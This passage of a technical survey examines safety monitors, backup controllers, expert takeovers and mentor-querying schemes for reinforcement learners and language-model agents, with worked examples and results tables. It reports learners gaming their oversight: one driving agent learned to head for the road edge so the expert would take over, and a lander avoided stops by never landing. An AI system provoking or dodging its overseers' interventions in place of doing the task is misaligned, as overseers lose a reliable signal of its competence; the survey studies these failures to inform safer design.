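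Suppose the car is 5 metres from the wall and moving at 2 metres per second, and the monitor checks it every half second. If the learner proposes to accelerate at 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 metres per second squared, the monitor brakes fully, so the next state is the same as if the learner had proposed full braking itself. A critic that learns from the proposals will therefore rate accelerating towards the wall as highly as braking. Drawing on earlier work, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* that this ambiguity biases the critic's estimates and slows learning. To detect it, a builder can plot the critic's estimate against the proposed action in states where overrides are common and look for a flat curve, which means that the critic does not distinguish between the actions.

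A hard switch also blocks the actor's update. That update multiplies the rate at which the value changes with the executed action by the rate at which the executed action changes with the actor's proposal. During an override, the backup's action does not depend on the proposal, so the second rate is zero and the actor learns nothing, as with deterministic advice under the product rule.

Cao and colleagues simulated a cart balancing a pole to see what happens when the backup controller steers towards a different position than the task requires. The backup always steered the cart to the centre of its track, while the learner had to hold it at the centre, or 10 or 20 centimetres to one side. With a hard switch, overrides became less frequent at first, but for the two off-centre targets they stopped declining after about 20,000 steps, and the critic's error rose sharply at the same time. A level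 override rate and a growing critic error in a training log together suggest that the learner has stopped learning from its overrides.

The learner also gets no practice in the states where the monitor overrides it. Because the advisor is always present during training, the builder cannot tell from the training log how the learner would behave in those states on its own. The builder has to run separate test episodes with the advisor off, preferably in a simulator, and compare the failure rates with and without the advisor.

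### Recording the proposed action or the executed one

A policy-gradient learner can record its own proposals and treat the advisor as part of the environment. The update is then correct, but the ambiguity about overridden actions remains. The learner can also use the probabilities of the mixed policy, as the Actor-Advisor does.

An off-policy learner can record the executed action instead. The critic then learns the true value of braking 5 metres from the wall, but the log contains no examples of accelerating there. The critic has to extrapolate from places where accelerating was harmless, so it may assign that action a high value, and the actor may keep proposing it.

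*SAFTER* records the executed action and also gives the actor information about how the filter would have changed its proposal. Its filter, a relative of the backup barrier function, makes the smallest correction that keeps a four-legged robot able to stop in time. If the robot proposes to walk diagonally towards a wall, the filter roughly removes the movement towards the wall and keeps the movement along it. With the filter's exact derivative, the actor can learn that proposing faster movement towards the wall doesn't change the executed action, while proposing faster movement along it does. A cruder calculation assumes that the executed action changes one for one with the proposal, so the actor may keep proposing movement towards the wall.

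The robots in this experiment trained on five maps and then had to cross three unfamiliar ones, each less like the training maps than the one before. The filter ran the same way in every test. Only the training differed, in how the actor's update treated the filter and whether the reward included a penalty for needing correction.

| Derivative used in training | Penalty for corrections | Success, small change | Success, medium change | Success, large change |
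|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Yes | 98.8% | 88.6% | 61.4% |
| One for one | Yes | 89.8% | 41.6% | 6.2% |
| Exact | No | 95.6% | 94.4% | 76.2% |
| One for one | No | 76.8% | 9.0% | 2.0% |

The derivative mattered far more than the penalty. Penalising corrections helped on the most familiar map and hurt on the other two when the derivative was exact. The penalty may have hurt because a learner trained to avoid corrections also avoids tight passages that the filter could have guided it through.

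### Marking rejected proposals as worthless

A learner can use both records. *RECREG*, which trains a task policy and a backup policy together, updates the estimate for the executed action with what actually happened. It also updates the estimate for any proposal that the monitor rejected. The target for each estimate is

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) if action a is acceptable in state s, and 0 otherwise.

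If rewards are never negative, no return can be below zero, so the learner gains nothing by continuing to propose actions it has learned the monitor will reject. An earlier method, Recovery RL, credits the proposed action with the result of the backup's action. The difference matters early in training, when the monitor may let through a dangerous, high-reward action because its safety estimate is poor. The learner can then get stuck proposing that action even after the monitor starts rejecting it.

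However, zero has to be the lowest possible value. If a robot loses 0.1 points with every step and seldom reaches its goal, a value of zero makes rejection look better than any real action. The builder can avoid this by using the lowest possible return instead.

The backup policy learns from a penalty of 1 for entering an unsafe state. The penalty is not discounted, so a crash in a hundred steps counts as much as a crash now. An action is acceptable if the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, after taking that action and then following the backup policy, is below the threshold for that step. The builder chooses a total risk, and the thresholds for all steps add up to no more than that total. For example, with a total of 5 per cent and episodes of 100 steps, each step could have a threshold of 0.05 per cent.

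The main safety theorem states that the total risk stays within this limit if the backup's risk from every starting state is also below it. These conditions do not seem sufficient as stated. If the limit is 5 per cent, the backup might have a 4 per cent risk at the start, which no later choice can remove, and the learner might then add up to 5 per cent, for a total of nearly 9. An assessor should subtract the backup's initial risk from the limit before dividing the rest among the later steps.

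If the designers know the environment's transition probabilities, the monitor can apply these thresholds correctly from the first step. Otherwise it has to estimate them, and the guarantee for the version that builds a model applies only after the learner has tried every action in every state about

(H/ε′)² |S| log(|A||S|/δ)

times, up to a constant factor. H is the number of steps within which danger must show itself, ε′ the permitted error, |S| and |A| the numbers of states and actions, and δ the permitted chance that the estimates fail. For 100 states, 4 actions, a horizon of 10 steps, an error of 1 per cent and a δ of 5 per cent, this comes to about 900 million tries of each action in each state. The guarantee is therefore no help at the start of training on a real machine.

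In a direct comparison with known probabilities, *RECREG* had higher returns than ProbShield, another method with formal guarantees, on all four small tasks. It scored 26.3 against 19.0 on one grid task and 0.995 against 0.966 on a small version of Pac-Man. Its measured safety met the target on three tasks. On the fourth it was 95.1 per cent against a target of 96, a shortfall no larger than the reported spread. Returns on that task were negative, so its rewards appear to break the theory's assumption.

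A larger version, which learns a model of its environment from images, played the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers before its oxygen runs out. One safety rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, so the method had to track how long the diver had been aboard. This version earned more reward than the methods it was compared with and rarely broke the rules. An unrestricted learner also rarely broke a second rule, which largely coincided with good play.

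### Blending the two actions

Cao and colleagues, who include Lui Sha of the Simplex architecture, propose to soften the switch itself. Their method, AutoSafe, carries out a weighted average of the learner's action and the backup's:

executed action = (1 − λ) × learner's action + λ × safe action.

The weight λ is 0 deep inside the safe region and reaches 1 at its boundary. If the learner draws its actions from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the executed action has mean (1 − λ)μ + λa, where a is the safe action, and variance (1 − λ)²σ². The learner therefore explores less as it approaches the boundary. Suppose the car's learner proposes to accelerate at 0.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, while the backup brakes at 0.5. With λ at 0.5, the car brakes at 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. With λ at 0.9, it brakes at 0.41 on average, with a standard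 deviation of 0.02.

With blending, different proposals lead to different executed actions, and the actor's update is scaled by 1 − λ. The actor still gets a tenth of the signal when λ is 0.9, but none when λ is 1, as with a hard switch. AutoSafe therefore helps by keeping the learner away from complete overrides and by providing a learning signal as λ approaches 1.

To set the weight, AutoSafe first scales the safety margin m so that it runs from 1 in a clearly safe state to 0 at the boundary. Then

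λ = (e^(p(1 − m)) − 1) / (e^p − 1),

where p controls how late the intervention comes. Halfway to the boundary, a p of 1 gives the backup a weight of 0.38, while a p of 10 gives it less than 0.01. When the margin has shrunk to 0.1, the weights are 0.85 and 0.37. The learner's network chooses p for each state, between 1 and 25, and learns it along with the actor.

This gives the learner some control over its own advisor. When Cao and colleagues moved the cart's target further from the centre, where the backup gave worse guidance, the learned p rose and the backup's influence fell. Because the learner can change p, the safety argument has to depend on a separate hard trigger, which sets λ to 1 as soon as the monitor detects an imminent violation, and on the backup's ability to recover from there.

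An older method, AdaLam, also blends a safe action with the learner's, but it adjusts the weight only to improve performance, not to enforce safety. In a simulated quadrotor, it averaged about 47,000 violations, compared with about 2,400 for a learner with no protection, though the variation between AdaLam's runs was very large.

### What the blend achieved

Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with a hard switch that used the same backup and monitor. The table gives averages over five runs, with the return before the semicolon and the number of safety violations after it. The threshold is the margin at which the backup takes over completely.

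| Simulated task | No protection | Hard switch | AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, threshold 0 | 478.6; 74.4 | 384.5; 0 | 477.7; 0 |
| Blood glucose, threshold 0 | −155.0; 24.4 | −124.0; 0 | −131.2; 0 |
| Quadrotor, threshold 0 | 0.6; 2,437.2 | 142.9; 53.6 | 498.0; 1.0 |
| Quadrotor, threshold 0.5 | 0.6; 2,437.2 | 17.5; 50.0 | 740.8; 0 |
| Four-legged robot, threshold 0 | 601.5; 1,895.6 | 1,558.6; 1.4 | 3,484.7; 1.0 |
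| Four-legged robot, threshold 0.5 | 601.5; 1,895.6 | 1,880.5; 0.2 | 2,015.2; 0 |

On the cart-pole task, the blend kept nearly all of the unprotected learner's return with no violations. The hard switch also had no violations, but it lost about a fifth of the return and its results varied widely between runs. On the blood glucose task, the hard switch did slightly better, so a smooth blend isn't always better.

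The paper's main results show no violations by AutoSafe on any task, but they mix two threshold settings. The figures for the quadrotor and the four-legged robot match the runs with a threshold of 0.5, although Cao and colleagues describe 0 as the default. At 0, AutoSafe averaged one violation on each of these machines. The likely causes are the gap between checks and the simplified linear model that the engineers used to calculate the recoverable region.

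Cao and colleagues also trained AutoSafe on a physical cart-pole. A Raspberry Pi, a small computer, chose the actions 50 times a second, while a remote workstation periodically sent it updated weights. They report that in three runs the system interacted safely, its performance improved and λ fell over time. The experiment is evidence that the blend can run at that speed. They tested only AutoSafe on the hardware, so the evidence for preferring it to a switch comes from simulation.

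### Two safe actions can make an unsafe one

A weighted average of two actions stays within the motors' limits if each limit is a simple range, but it may still be unsafe. Suppose a robot is heading for a post. The learner steers 20 degrees left and the backup steers 20 degrees right, and either action would clear the post. With λ at 0.5, the average is straight ahead, so the robot hits the post.

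The theory behind AutoSafe's weight assumes this case away. Cao and colleagues derive an ideal λ on the assumption that the safety margin changes in a straight line from the learner's action to the backup's. If the learner's margin, after an allowance for its randomness, is −0.2 and the backup's is 0.3, then the smallest sufficient weight is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3), or 0.4. In front of the post, the margin is positive for both actions and negative in between, so the formula would see no danger in either one and give no warning about their average. (AutoSafe uses this formula only as a model for its own rule, which has the same blind spot because it looks at the state and not at the blended action.)

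The hard trigger should still prevent the collision if the backup can recover when it takes over, but until then the robot will keep driving toward the post. A builder can have the monitor check the blended action, or design a backup that passes the post on whichever side the learner has chosen. A filter that looks for the nearest safe action avoids the problem because it leaves the left turn unchanged.

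### Learning from an expert's takeovers

A backup that only brakes teaches the learner little about how to do the task. An expert's takeovers teach more, because they show what a competent driver does in the situations the learner handles badly. But if the learner is credited with the reward the expert earns during takeovers, it can learn to provoke them.

*Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) shows in a driving simulator that a learner can come to rely on being overridden. A trained expert policy took over whenever the learner chose an action that the expert was very unlikely to choose. The learner trained on 100 road scenes and then drove alone on 50 others. When takeovers carried no penalty, it learned to drive straight for the edge of the road and leave the rest to the expert. It completed none of the test drives without the expert.

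The full method limits takeovers and penalises the learner for them, adjusting the penalty according to how far the learner exceeds the limit. To compensate for recording only executed actions, it also trains the critic, for each takeover, to give a higher value to the expert's action and a lower value to the action the learner would have chosen in the same state. After about 200,000 steps, or 11 hours of driving, the learner reached its destination in 85 per cent of test drives, compared with 86 per cent for the expert and 65 per cent for a comparable learner with a safety constraint but no expert. The learner trained with the expert averaged 0.56 collisions per drive, compared with the expert's 1.26.

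These results help explain when a builder should penalise overrides. The penalty was essential here because a takeover by a skilled driver earned reward. In the experiments with the four-legged robot, the correction only kept the robot from walking into things, so the learner had less to gain from it and the penalty had mixed effects. SAILR also penalises overrides. Before adding a penalty, a builder can check whether episodes with many overrides earn as much as those with few. If they do, the learner has no incentive to improve without a penalty.

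Peng and colleagues prove an upper bound on the expected number of failures during training, with later failures discounted:

(ε / (1 − γ)) × (1 + 1/η + γK / (1 − γ)).

ε is the highest probability that the expert fails at any one step, η the likelihood below which it rejects an action, and K the size of the largest set of actions it will accept in any state. With γ at 0.99, η at 0.05 and K at 1, the bound is 12,000 times ε. To keep it below 0.01, the expert could fail at most once in 1.2 million steps. The simulated expert, which collided more than once per drive, was nowhere near this standard, so the theorem provides little assurance about the experiment. It does express the right dependence, and learners guided by weaker experts had more accidents in training and earned less.

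In a further trial with a human supervisor, the method reached 90 per cent success after 15,000 steps, while the learner with a constraint and no expert took 185,000 steps to reach a similar rate. But people are less consistent than a trained policy, and those studied by Teegavarapu and colleagues often took over only after progress had stalled.

### When the only lesson is to avoid being stopped

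The simplest human override is an emergency stop, which signals that something was wrong but not what to do instead. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) examines what a learner can conclude from stops alone.

In one experiment, a simulated spacecraft has to land, and a supervisor stops it if it descends too fast near the ground. A method called RLIF, which trains the learner only to avoid stops, produced a spacecraft that avoided them all by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

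The explanation describes each policy by the share of time it spends on each combination of state and action, with later steps discounted. The possible sets of shares form a many-sided solid, and the expected rate of stops is a linear function on it, so the policies with the fewest stops make up one of its faces, edges or corners. A supervisor who stops every departure from the best policy reduces this set to a single point, so avoiding stops means doing the task perfectly. A supervisor who objects to only one action in one state leaves almost the whole solid. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative the stops are by the difference in true reward between the best and worst policies in the set.

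The paper's method, RIFT, chooses among these policies by starting from an earlier policy that already has some skill at the task, for instance from imitating people. The learner loses 1 point for a stop, plus ω times the KL divergence from the earlier policy, the same penalty that keeps a language model near its base model. Suppose the earlier policy gives a normal landing a probability of 0.6, hovering 0.3 and a steep dive 0.1, that only the dive brings a stop, and that ω is 0.1. In a single decision, the dive's weight shrinks by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the other two probabilities become 0.67 and 0.33. Landing remains twice as likely as hovering, whereas a learner with no earlier policy would have no reason to prefer landing.

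In simulated landing, running and walking tasks, RIFT did better than RLIF across a range of supervisors. The gap was largest when stops carried little information and the earlier policy was good. RIFT also did better when stops were delayed, which makes it harder to identify the action that caused them. An earlier policy did not help RIFT if it had no independent knowledge of the task. Pronovost and colleagues built one such policy by training it only to avoid stops. It succeeded in nearly half of its attempts, and further training with RIFT hardly changed that figure.

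All the supervisors in these experiments were programs, most of which had access to the optimal policy and stopped the learner when its action was too much worse than the optimal one. Even a well-informed human would intervene less consistently. The geometric argument is still a good reason not to treat a falling override rate as proof of progress, because a warehouse robot that parks in a corner will never need a supervisor to step in.

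### Keeping the advisor on, leaving it off or adding it late

On a real machine, the advisor has to be on from the first step if early mistakes can do harm. In a simulator, the builder can add the advisor later. A learner that trains alone experiences the consequences of its own mistakes, but it doesn't learn how the advisor will respond. When the builder adds the advisor, the learner's estimates are still based on choosing every action itself, like those of the Q-learner in the two-state example, so it needs more training with the advisor before anyone judges how well the pair works.

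According to *SAFTER*, Bejarano and colleagues found in 2025 that filtering during training helps a policy account for the filter's interventions and learn from less experience. The new experiments with the four-legged robot suggest that the benefit depends on the filter. With a filter that checked whether the robot could still stop, the learner first reached 90 per cent success in training after 4.06 million steps, 30.6 per cent fewer than with no filter (which implies about 5.9 million without one). With filters that checked only whether the robot was safe at that moment, it needed about 6.2 million steps, slightly more than with no filter.

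The same experiments measured how much the robots depended on the filter by switching it off after training. On the maps used in training, robots trained with the recoverability filter succeeded in 99.7 per cent of attempts with the filter and 95.1 per cent without it. For robots trained with one of the filters for present safety, success fell from 90.1 to 76.6 per cent. The first group had largely learned to behave safely, but removing the filter still raised its failure rate about sixteenfold, from 0.3 to 4.9 per cent, even on familiar maps.

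Fading the advisor out during training is risky for the same reason. When Cao and colleagues gradually reduced the safe controller's weight in AdaLam, violations became frequent as the learner took over, and the resulting data were too uninformative for it to recover. A builder who wants to eventually remove the advisor should first measure how often the learner fails without any protection in a simulator, including on unfamiliar maps, and should keep the advisor on the real machine until that rate is acceptable.

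## Asking a mentor or a stronger agent for help

The safeguards described so far depend on a backup policy or an expert that someone can write, train or check in advance. For some tasks, nobody can do that or even say which states are safe. The learner then has to ask a mentor who knows more. A mentor's time is limited, so the learner must also decide when to ask.

### The Heaven or Hell problem

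Suppose a learner controls a plant and must open one of two unlabelled valves. One starts the cooling system, and the plant runs well from then on. The other floods the plant and ruins it permanently. The learner has never seen anyone open either valve. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

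Suppose a running plant earns 1 point per step and a ruined one earns nothing. If the learner opens the left valve with probability p, over T steps it loses (1 − p)T points on average when the left valve is the good one, and pT when the right valve is. These losses add up to T, so in at least one of the two cases the learner loses half or more of what it could have earned. A better learning rule would not help, because the learner has no information before the choice and cannot recover from a wrong one.

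Theorists measure such losses as regret, the reward lost compared with a stated reference policy. They usually count a task as learnable if regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, T, so that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero, but with the two valves this average never shrinks.

Most of the theory avoids the problem by assumption. Kosoy (2019) explains in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that researchers either assume the environment contains no traps or divide time into episodes and don't count the learner's earlier mistakes against it. Algorithms built on these assumptions explore so thoroughly that they eventually enter every trap they meet. Some researchers compare the learner with a reference policy that starts from the learner's current state. A learner that has flooded the plant then gets a perfect score, because no policy could earn any reward from that state.

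The learner therefore needs outside knowledge. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) examines what a learner can achieve without a mentor when a single action may cause irreparable harm. It contains two impossibility results and a cautious algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than time if the inputs come from a fixed distribution. But that learner can abstain, which is not an option with the two valves.

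An agent with a mentor can find out which valve to open by asking one question. But a real machine faces millions of decisions and can ask about only a few of them.

### Acting on the worst plausible model

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a learner that keeps a collection of world-models, each a complete account of how the environment responds to actions. The learner assigns each model a probability of being the true one and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each observation. To choose an action, it selects models in order of probability, highest first, until their total probability exceeds a fixed threshold β, then follows the policy whose worst expected return across those models is highest.

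Suppose four models of the plant have weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02. On a scale from 0 to 1, they predict returns of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0 from opening a valve, and all predict 0.5 from leaving it shut. With β at 0.85, the learner considers only the first two models. The worst predicted return from opening the valve is then 0.8, so the learner opens it. With β at 0.95, it also considers the third model, which lowers the worst predicted return to 0.1, so it leaves the valve shut.

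A learner this cautious would seldom discover anything, so it needs a mentor to show what is possible. At each step it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates X, the return that this mentor would earn in that world. Y is the best worst-case return the learner could secure by itself. The mentor takes the step if

X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0,

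where Z is a positive random number, drawn for example evenly from 0 to 2. If X is 0.9 and Y is 0.5, the learner asks whenever Z is below 0.4, which is one time in five. Because Z can be very small, even a slight advantage for the mentor leads to a question now and then.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the learner's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's and the chance of asking falls to zero. The proof assumes that the learner's collections contain the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that the rewards it actually receives never fall below some positive minimum. The learner can also outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that earns 1 point and one that earns half a point, and the learner ends up choosing the better action more than half the time.

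These two results give no rate, so a builder cannot use them to work out whether the learner needs a thousand questions or a trillion. They also compare the two policies from the learner's current position, so a learner could satisfy them even after ruining the plant.

Safety rests on a separate theorem. Take any event E that has not yet happened. The probability that the learner will ever be the first to cause it is at most

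(1 − β) / (c w),

where w is the weight that the true model has at the start. To define c, imagine a twin of the true model, like those in the earlier argument about KL penalties, that makes the same predictions until E happens. This one predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Its starting weight is c times w, and the ratio between the two weights stays the same until E happens. If β is high enough, the twin remains among the models the learner considers. The worst-case return from causing E is then zero, so the learner does something else, or asks the mentor if every option looks equally bad. In the earlier argument the twins allowed harmful novelty at low cost, but here the twin prevents novelty.

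The theorem requires only that E be simple enough to compute that the collection includes the twin. Nobody has to describe E in advance, or even recognise it when it happens.

But the pessimism parameter β may have to be extreme. If the true model starts with a weight of 0.01 and its twin with a thousandth of that, keeping the probability below 1 per cent requires β to be at least 0.9999999. Even if a long period under the mentor's control raised the true model's weight to 0.5 before the learner took over, β would still have to be at least 0.999995. The theory guarantees performance in the limit for any β, but it doesn't show how much longer a more pessimistic learner takes to reach it.

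The theorem also treats good and bad events alike. The learner avoids switching on a new alarm for the first time for the same reason it avoids flooding the plant. If the mentor once causes a small spill, the theorem no longer covers spills. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the method is tractable only for very simple collections of models, so it is a target for practical methods to approximate.

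### Taking only actions the mentor might take

Kosoy's learner operates in a smaller world, with finitely many states and actions. The learner knows the reward of each state and has a list of N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis describes both how the environment works and how the mentor behaves. At each step, the learner either acts or delegates the step to the mentor and watches what happens.

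In every state, the mentor must avoid actions that destroy long-term value, and it must take one of the best long-term actions with a probability above some ε. It may otherwise perform badly. For example, where no action destroys long-term value, a mentor that chooses at random meets both conditions if ε is small enough, even though a learner that always delegated to it would earn little reward.

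At the start of each fixed-length interval, the learner draws one hypothesis according to the current probabilities and adopts the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether, under every remaining hypothesis, the mentor might take that action. Since the mentor never takes a fatal action, an action that passes this check is safe whichever of those hypotheses is true. If the action fails the check, the learner delegates to the mentor. It then updates the probabilities and drops any hypothesis that has become too unlikely.

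In the two-valve example, the first hypothesis is that the left valve is the good one and the mentor will open it, and the second is that both are true of the right valve instead. Neither valve passes the check at first, so the learner delegates to the mentor. The mentor opens the left valve, which rules out the second hypothesis, so the learner can open the left valve itself in any later plant of the same kind.

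Regret in this theory is relative to the best possible policy, not only the mentor's. Kosoy uses discounted rewards with discount factor γ, so the learner's horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. The bound on average regret shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4), while the bound on the number of delegations grows in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the regret bound falls to a tenth and the delegation bound rises only tenfold.

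The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of hypotheses, N, grows, because the regret bound grows slightly faster than N^1.5. Ten independent yes-or-no questions about the plant produce 1,024 hypotheses, which multiply the bound by more than 30,000. Ignoring constants, the horizon would then have to exceed about 10¹⁸ steps before the bound became informative. The learner might do much better than this worst-case bound, but the theorem does not guarantee it. There is also a small chance that the learner drops the true hypothesis because bad luck made it look unlikely, so the check on actions can fail too.

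### Asking in unfamiliar states

A machine with cameras almost never sees exactly the same state twice, and nobody could list every hypothesis about its surroundings. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore uses similarity between states. The learner follows its own judgement when a state resembles one the mentor has already dealt with, and asks the mentor for help when it doesn't.

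Let μₜ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step t by taking action a in state s, given that no catastrophe has happened before. The chance of getting through all T steps is the product

μ₁(s₁, a₁) × μ₂(s₂, a₂) × … × μ_T(s_T, a_T).

The learner tries to make this product nearly as large as the mentor's. The total added risk has to approach zero as T grows. A low average risk per step is not enough, because small risks add up over many steps, as they do under soft advice.

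To transfer advice between states, the learner relies on an assumption called local generalisation. If π_M is the mentor's policy, then

| μₜ(s, π_M(s)) − μₜ(s, π_M(s′)) | ≤ L × (distance between s and s′),

where L is a constant. In words, if the mentor's answer for one state is used in a nearby state, the added risk is at most proportional to the distance. With L at 0.5 and a distance of 0.02, it is at most 1 percentage point. The learner does not need to know L, but it must be able to measure how far the current state is from those it has asked about.

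This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any learner that asks at a falling rate is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor is perfectly safe. In their proof, the possible states form a line divided into many short sections, and the correct action in one section does not help predict the correct action in the next, so a learner that asks too seldom has to guess in most sections.

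The mentor's policy must therefore also come from a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of states for which the class can produce every possible combination of answers. The class of rules of the form "slow down if the obstacle is closer than x metres" has a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule can slow the machine at the greater of two distances but not at the smaller. With this measure, the theory also requires the states to be reasonably spread out, so that an adversary can't keep choosing the exact state that fools the learner.

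The 2025 paper extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. Its proof starts with a solution to an easy problem and converts it, in three steps, into solutions to successively harder problems.

1. In the easy problem, the mentor reveals the right action after every step and no mistake is fatal. A standard method makes few mistakes here, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of T. To save questions, the learner asks at only about k of the T steps, chosen at random, and trains on those answers. This multiplies the bound on mistakes by T/k.
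2. Mistakes can now be fatal. The learner follows the standard method's suggestion only if it has already seen the mentor choose that action in a state within a distance ε. Otherwise it asks and does what the mentor says. A mistake in a familiar state then adds a risk of at most Lε, so the total added risk is at most Lε times the number of mistakes.
3. The learner now also has to earn reward. Plaut and colleagues split its regret into the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor would and the loss from choosing worse actions in the states it does reach. Low added risk limits both losses, and the regret is at most T + 1 times the bound on that risk.

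The third conversion needs no change to the algorithm. The learner never sees the values of μ, so the guarantee in the second step holds simultaneously for every μ that satisfies local generalisation, including functions that describe where each action leads.

With suitable values of k and ε, regret and the number of questions both grow roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The exponent is below 1, so the average regret and the rate of asking both fall to zero. The mentor doesn't have to be optimal, and the regret compares the learner with the mentor from the same starting state. A learner that ruins the plant while its mentor would have kept it running therefore counts as a failure.

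The rate of asking falls extremely slowly when n, the number of dimensions of the state, is large. Ignoring constants, it drops to a tenth only after 10^(2n+2) steps. That is 10,000 steps for one dimension but 10²² for ten, which would take a machine that makes 1,000 decisions a second about 300 billion years. The fall is this slow because the learner needs about (1/ε)ⁿ answers to have one within a distance ε of every state.

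Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It takes a lot of computation and relies on a perfect measure of the distance between states, and detecting unfamiliar inputs is still a major open problem. They suggest starting with a set of recorded examples, so that the mentor would not have to answer many of the early questions.

### What each guarantee requires

| | Cohen and Hutter | Kosoy | Plaut and colleagues (2025) |
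|---|---|---|---|
| States | Unlimited; may depend on the whole history | Finite | Infinite, with n dimensions |
| Reference for performance | The mentor, from the learner's current position | The best policy | The mentor, from the same start |
| Requirement on the mentor | A policy in the learner's collection; causes no catastrophe itself | Never destroys long-term value; sometimes takes a best action | A policy from a known, learnable class; answers that carry over to similar states |
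| Speed | No rate | Known rate, slow with many hypotheses | Known rate, very slow with many dimensions |
| Computation | Infeasible except for very simple models | Feasible for a short list of hypotheses | Expensive, and needs a perfect measure of similarity |

Kosoy's approach is the most attractive if a builder can list the possible faults of a small machine, because it can approach the best performance even with a mediocre mentor. For anything with a camera, asking for help in unfamiliar states is the most natural design, but the guarantee is then too slow to provide much assurance. Cohen and Hutter's theorem covers the widest range of environments and dangers, but no one can run the learner it describes.

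In all three theories, the mentor's answer arrives before the learner has to act. But a robot that is about to drop a glass cannot wait for a person to read a message. The builder has to make sure the machine can wait safely, which may require a small backup policy after all. A backup policy that only has to keep the machine still is much easier to design than one that can handle every danger.

The human supervisors in the earlier experiments often stepped in only after the robot had stalled. A mentor that answers questions doesn't have to notice the problem, because the learner asks for help. But the mentor's answer can still be wrong. In 2024, Plaut and colleagues wrote that if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for a high-stakes task, it may be better not to use AI for it.

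### A small language model that defers to a larger one

Agents built on language models now ask for help in a similar way, and the mentor is often another model. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) pair a small, cheap model with a larger, more expensive one. At each step, the small model reads the situation, writes out its reasoning and proposes an action. If its uncertainty about the action exceeds a threshold, the larger model reasons from scratch, and the agent carries out the action that model chooses.

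The most successful measure of uncertainty was based on perplexity. A language model assigns a probability p to each token (a word or part of a word) it writes, and the measure is the average of −log p over the tokens of the proposed action. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give a score of 0.34. If all three had probability 0.99, the score would be 0.01.

To set the threshold, the researchers ran the small model alone on 100 practice episodes and chose the value that would have triggered about five calls to the larger model per episode. They tested the agents on 400 simulated, text-based household tasks from ALFWorld and on 200 episodes of MiniGrid, in which an agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. An episode failed if the agent had not finished after 50 steps.

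| Agent | ALFWorld: success | ALFWorld: cost | MiniGrid: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone (Qwen3-80B) | 68.3% | $9.22 | 85.5% |
| Deferring at random steps | 77.0% | $14.15 | 93.0% |
| Deferring when perplexity is high | 80.8% | $16.25 | 95.0% |
| Large model alone (GPT-5.2) | 78.3% | $45.21 | 99.0% |

On the household tasks, the pair did as well as the large model alone for about a third of the cost, and used the large model at about 15 per cent of steps. Piatrashyn and colleagues describe the extra cost compared with the small model as modest. That description fits Llama3.3-70B, the other small model they tried, where the cost rose by 5 per cent, but not Qwen3-80B, where it rose by 76 per cent. On MiniGrid, the pair failed five times as often as the large model alone.

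The comparison with random deferral is the most informative for safety. Handing over steps at random produced 8.7 of the 12.5 percentage points gained on the household tasks, so most of the benefit came from having a better model make some of the decisions. The uncertainty signal added the other 3.8 points, a difference little larger than its standard error. The signal probably does help, because the researchers report that deferral guided by uncertainty beat random deferral for every pair of models.

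### Calibrated requests for help

A threshold chosen to fit a budget gives no guarantee about errors. *Robots That Ask for Help* (Ren et al., 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model. KnowNo sets the threshold using conformal prediction, a statistical technique that provides such a guarantee under stated conditions.

The robot treats each decision as a multiple-choice question, and the language model gives every option a confidence score. The builder first collects a set of calibration tasks for which the right option is known. Suppose there are 99 tasks and the builder will accept an error rate of 10 per cent. The builder ranks the tasks by the confidence the model gave the right option, from highest to lowest, and takes the 90th value as the threshold. If that value is 0.25, the robot will keep every option scoring at least 0.25 in future decisions. It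 acts alone if only one option remains and asks a person if there are several.

When someone says "bring me the cup" and there are two cups on the table, the model might give the red cup a score of 0.5, the blue cup 0.4 and a plate 0.1. Both cups stay in the set, so the robot asks which one the person wants. If the scores were 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, it would fetch the red cup without asking.

If new tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks, the set contains the right option at least 90 per cent of the time on average. For plans with several steps, the calibration has to cover the whole plan, because errors at individual steps add up.

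The average error rate can also be lower than the rate among decisions the robot makes alone, where errors matter most. Suppose the robot faces 1,000 tasks, asks for help in 500 and acts alone in the rest. The guarantee allows about 100 sets without the right option, and all of them could occur in the tasks it does alone. One in five of its independent actions would then be wrong, even though the method had met its 10 per cent target. An assessor should therefore ask for the error rate among the decisions the robot made without help.

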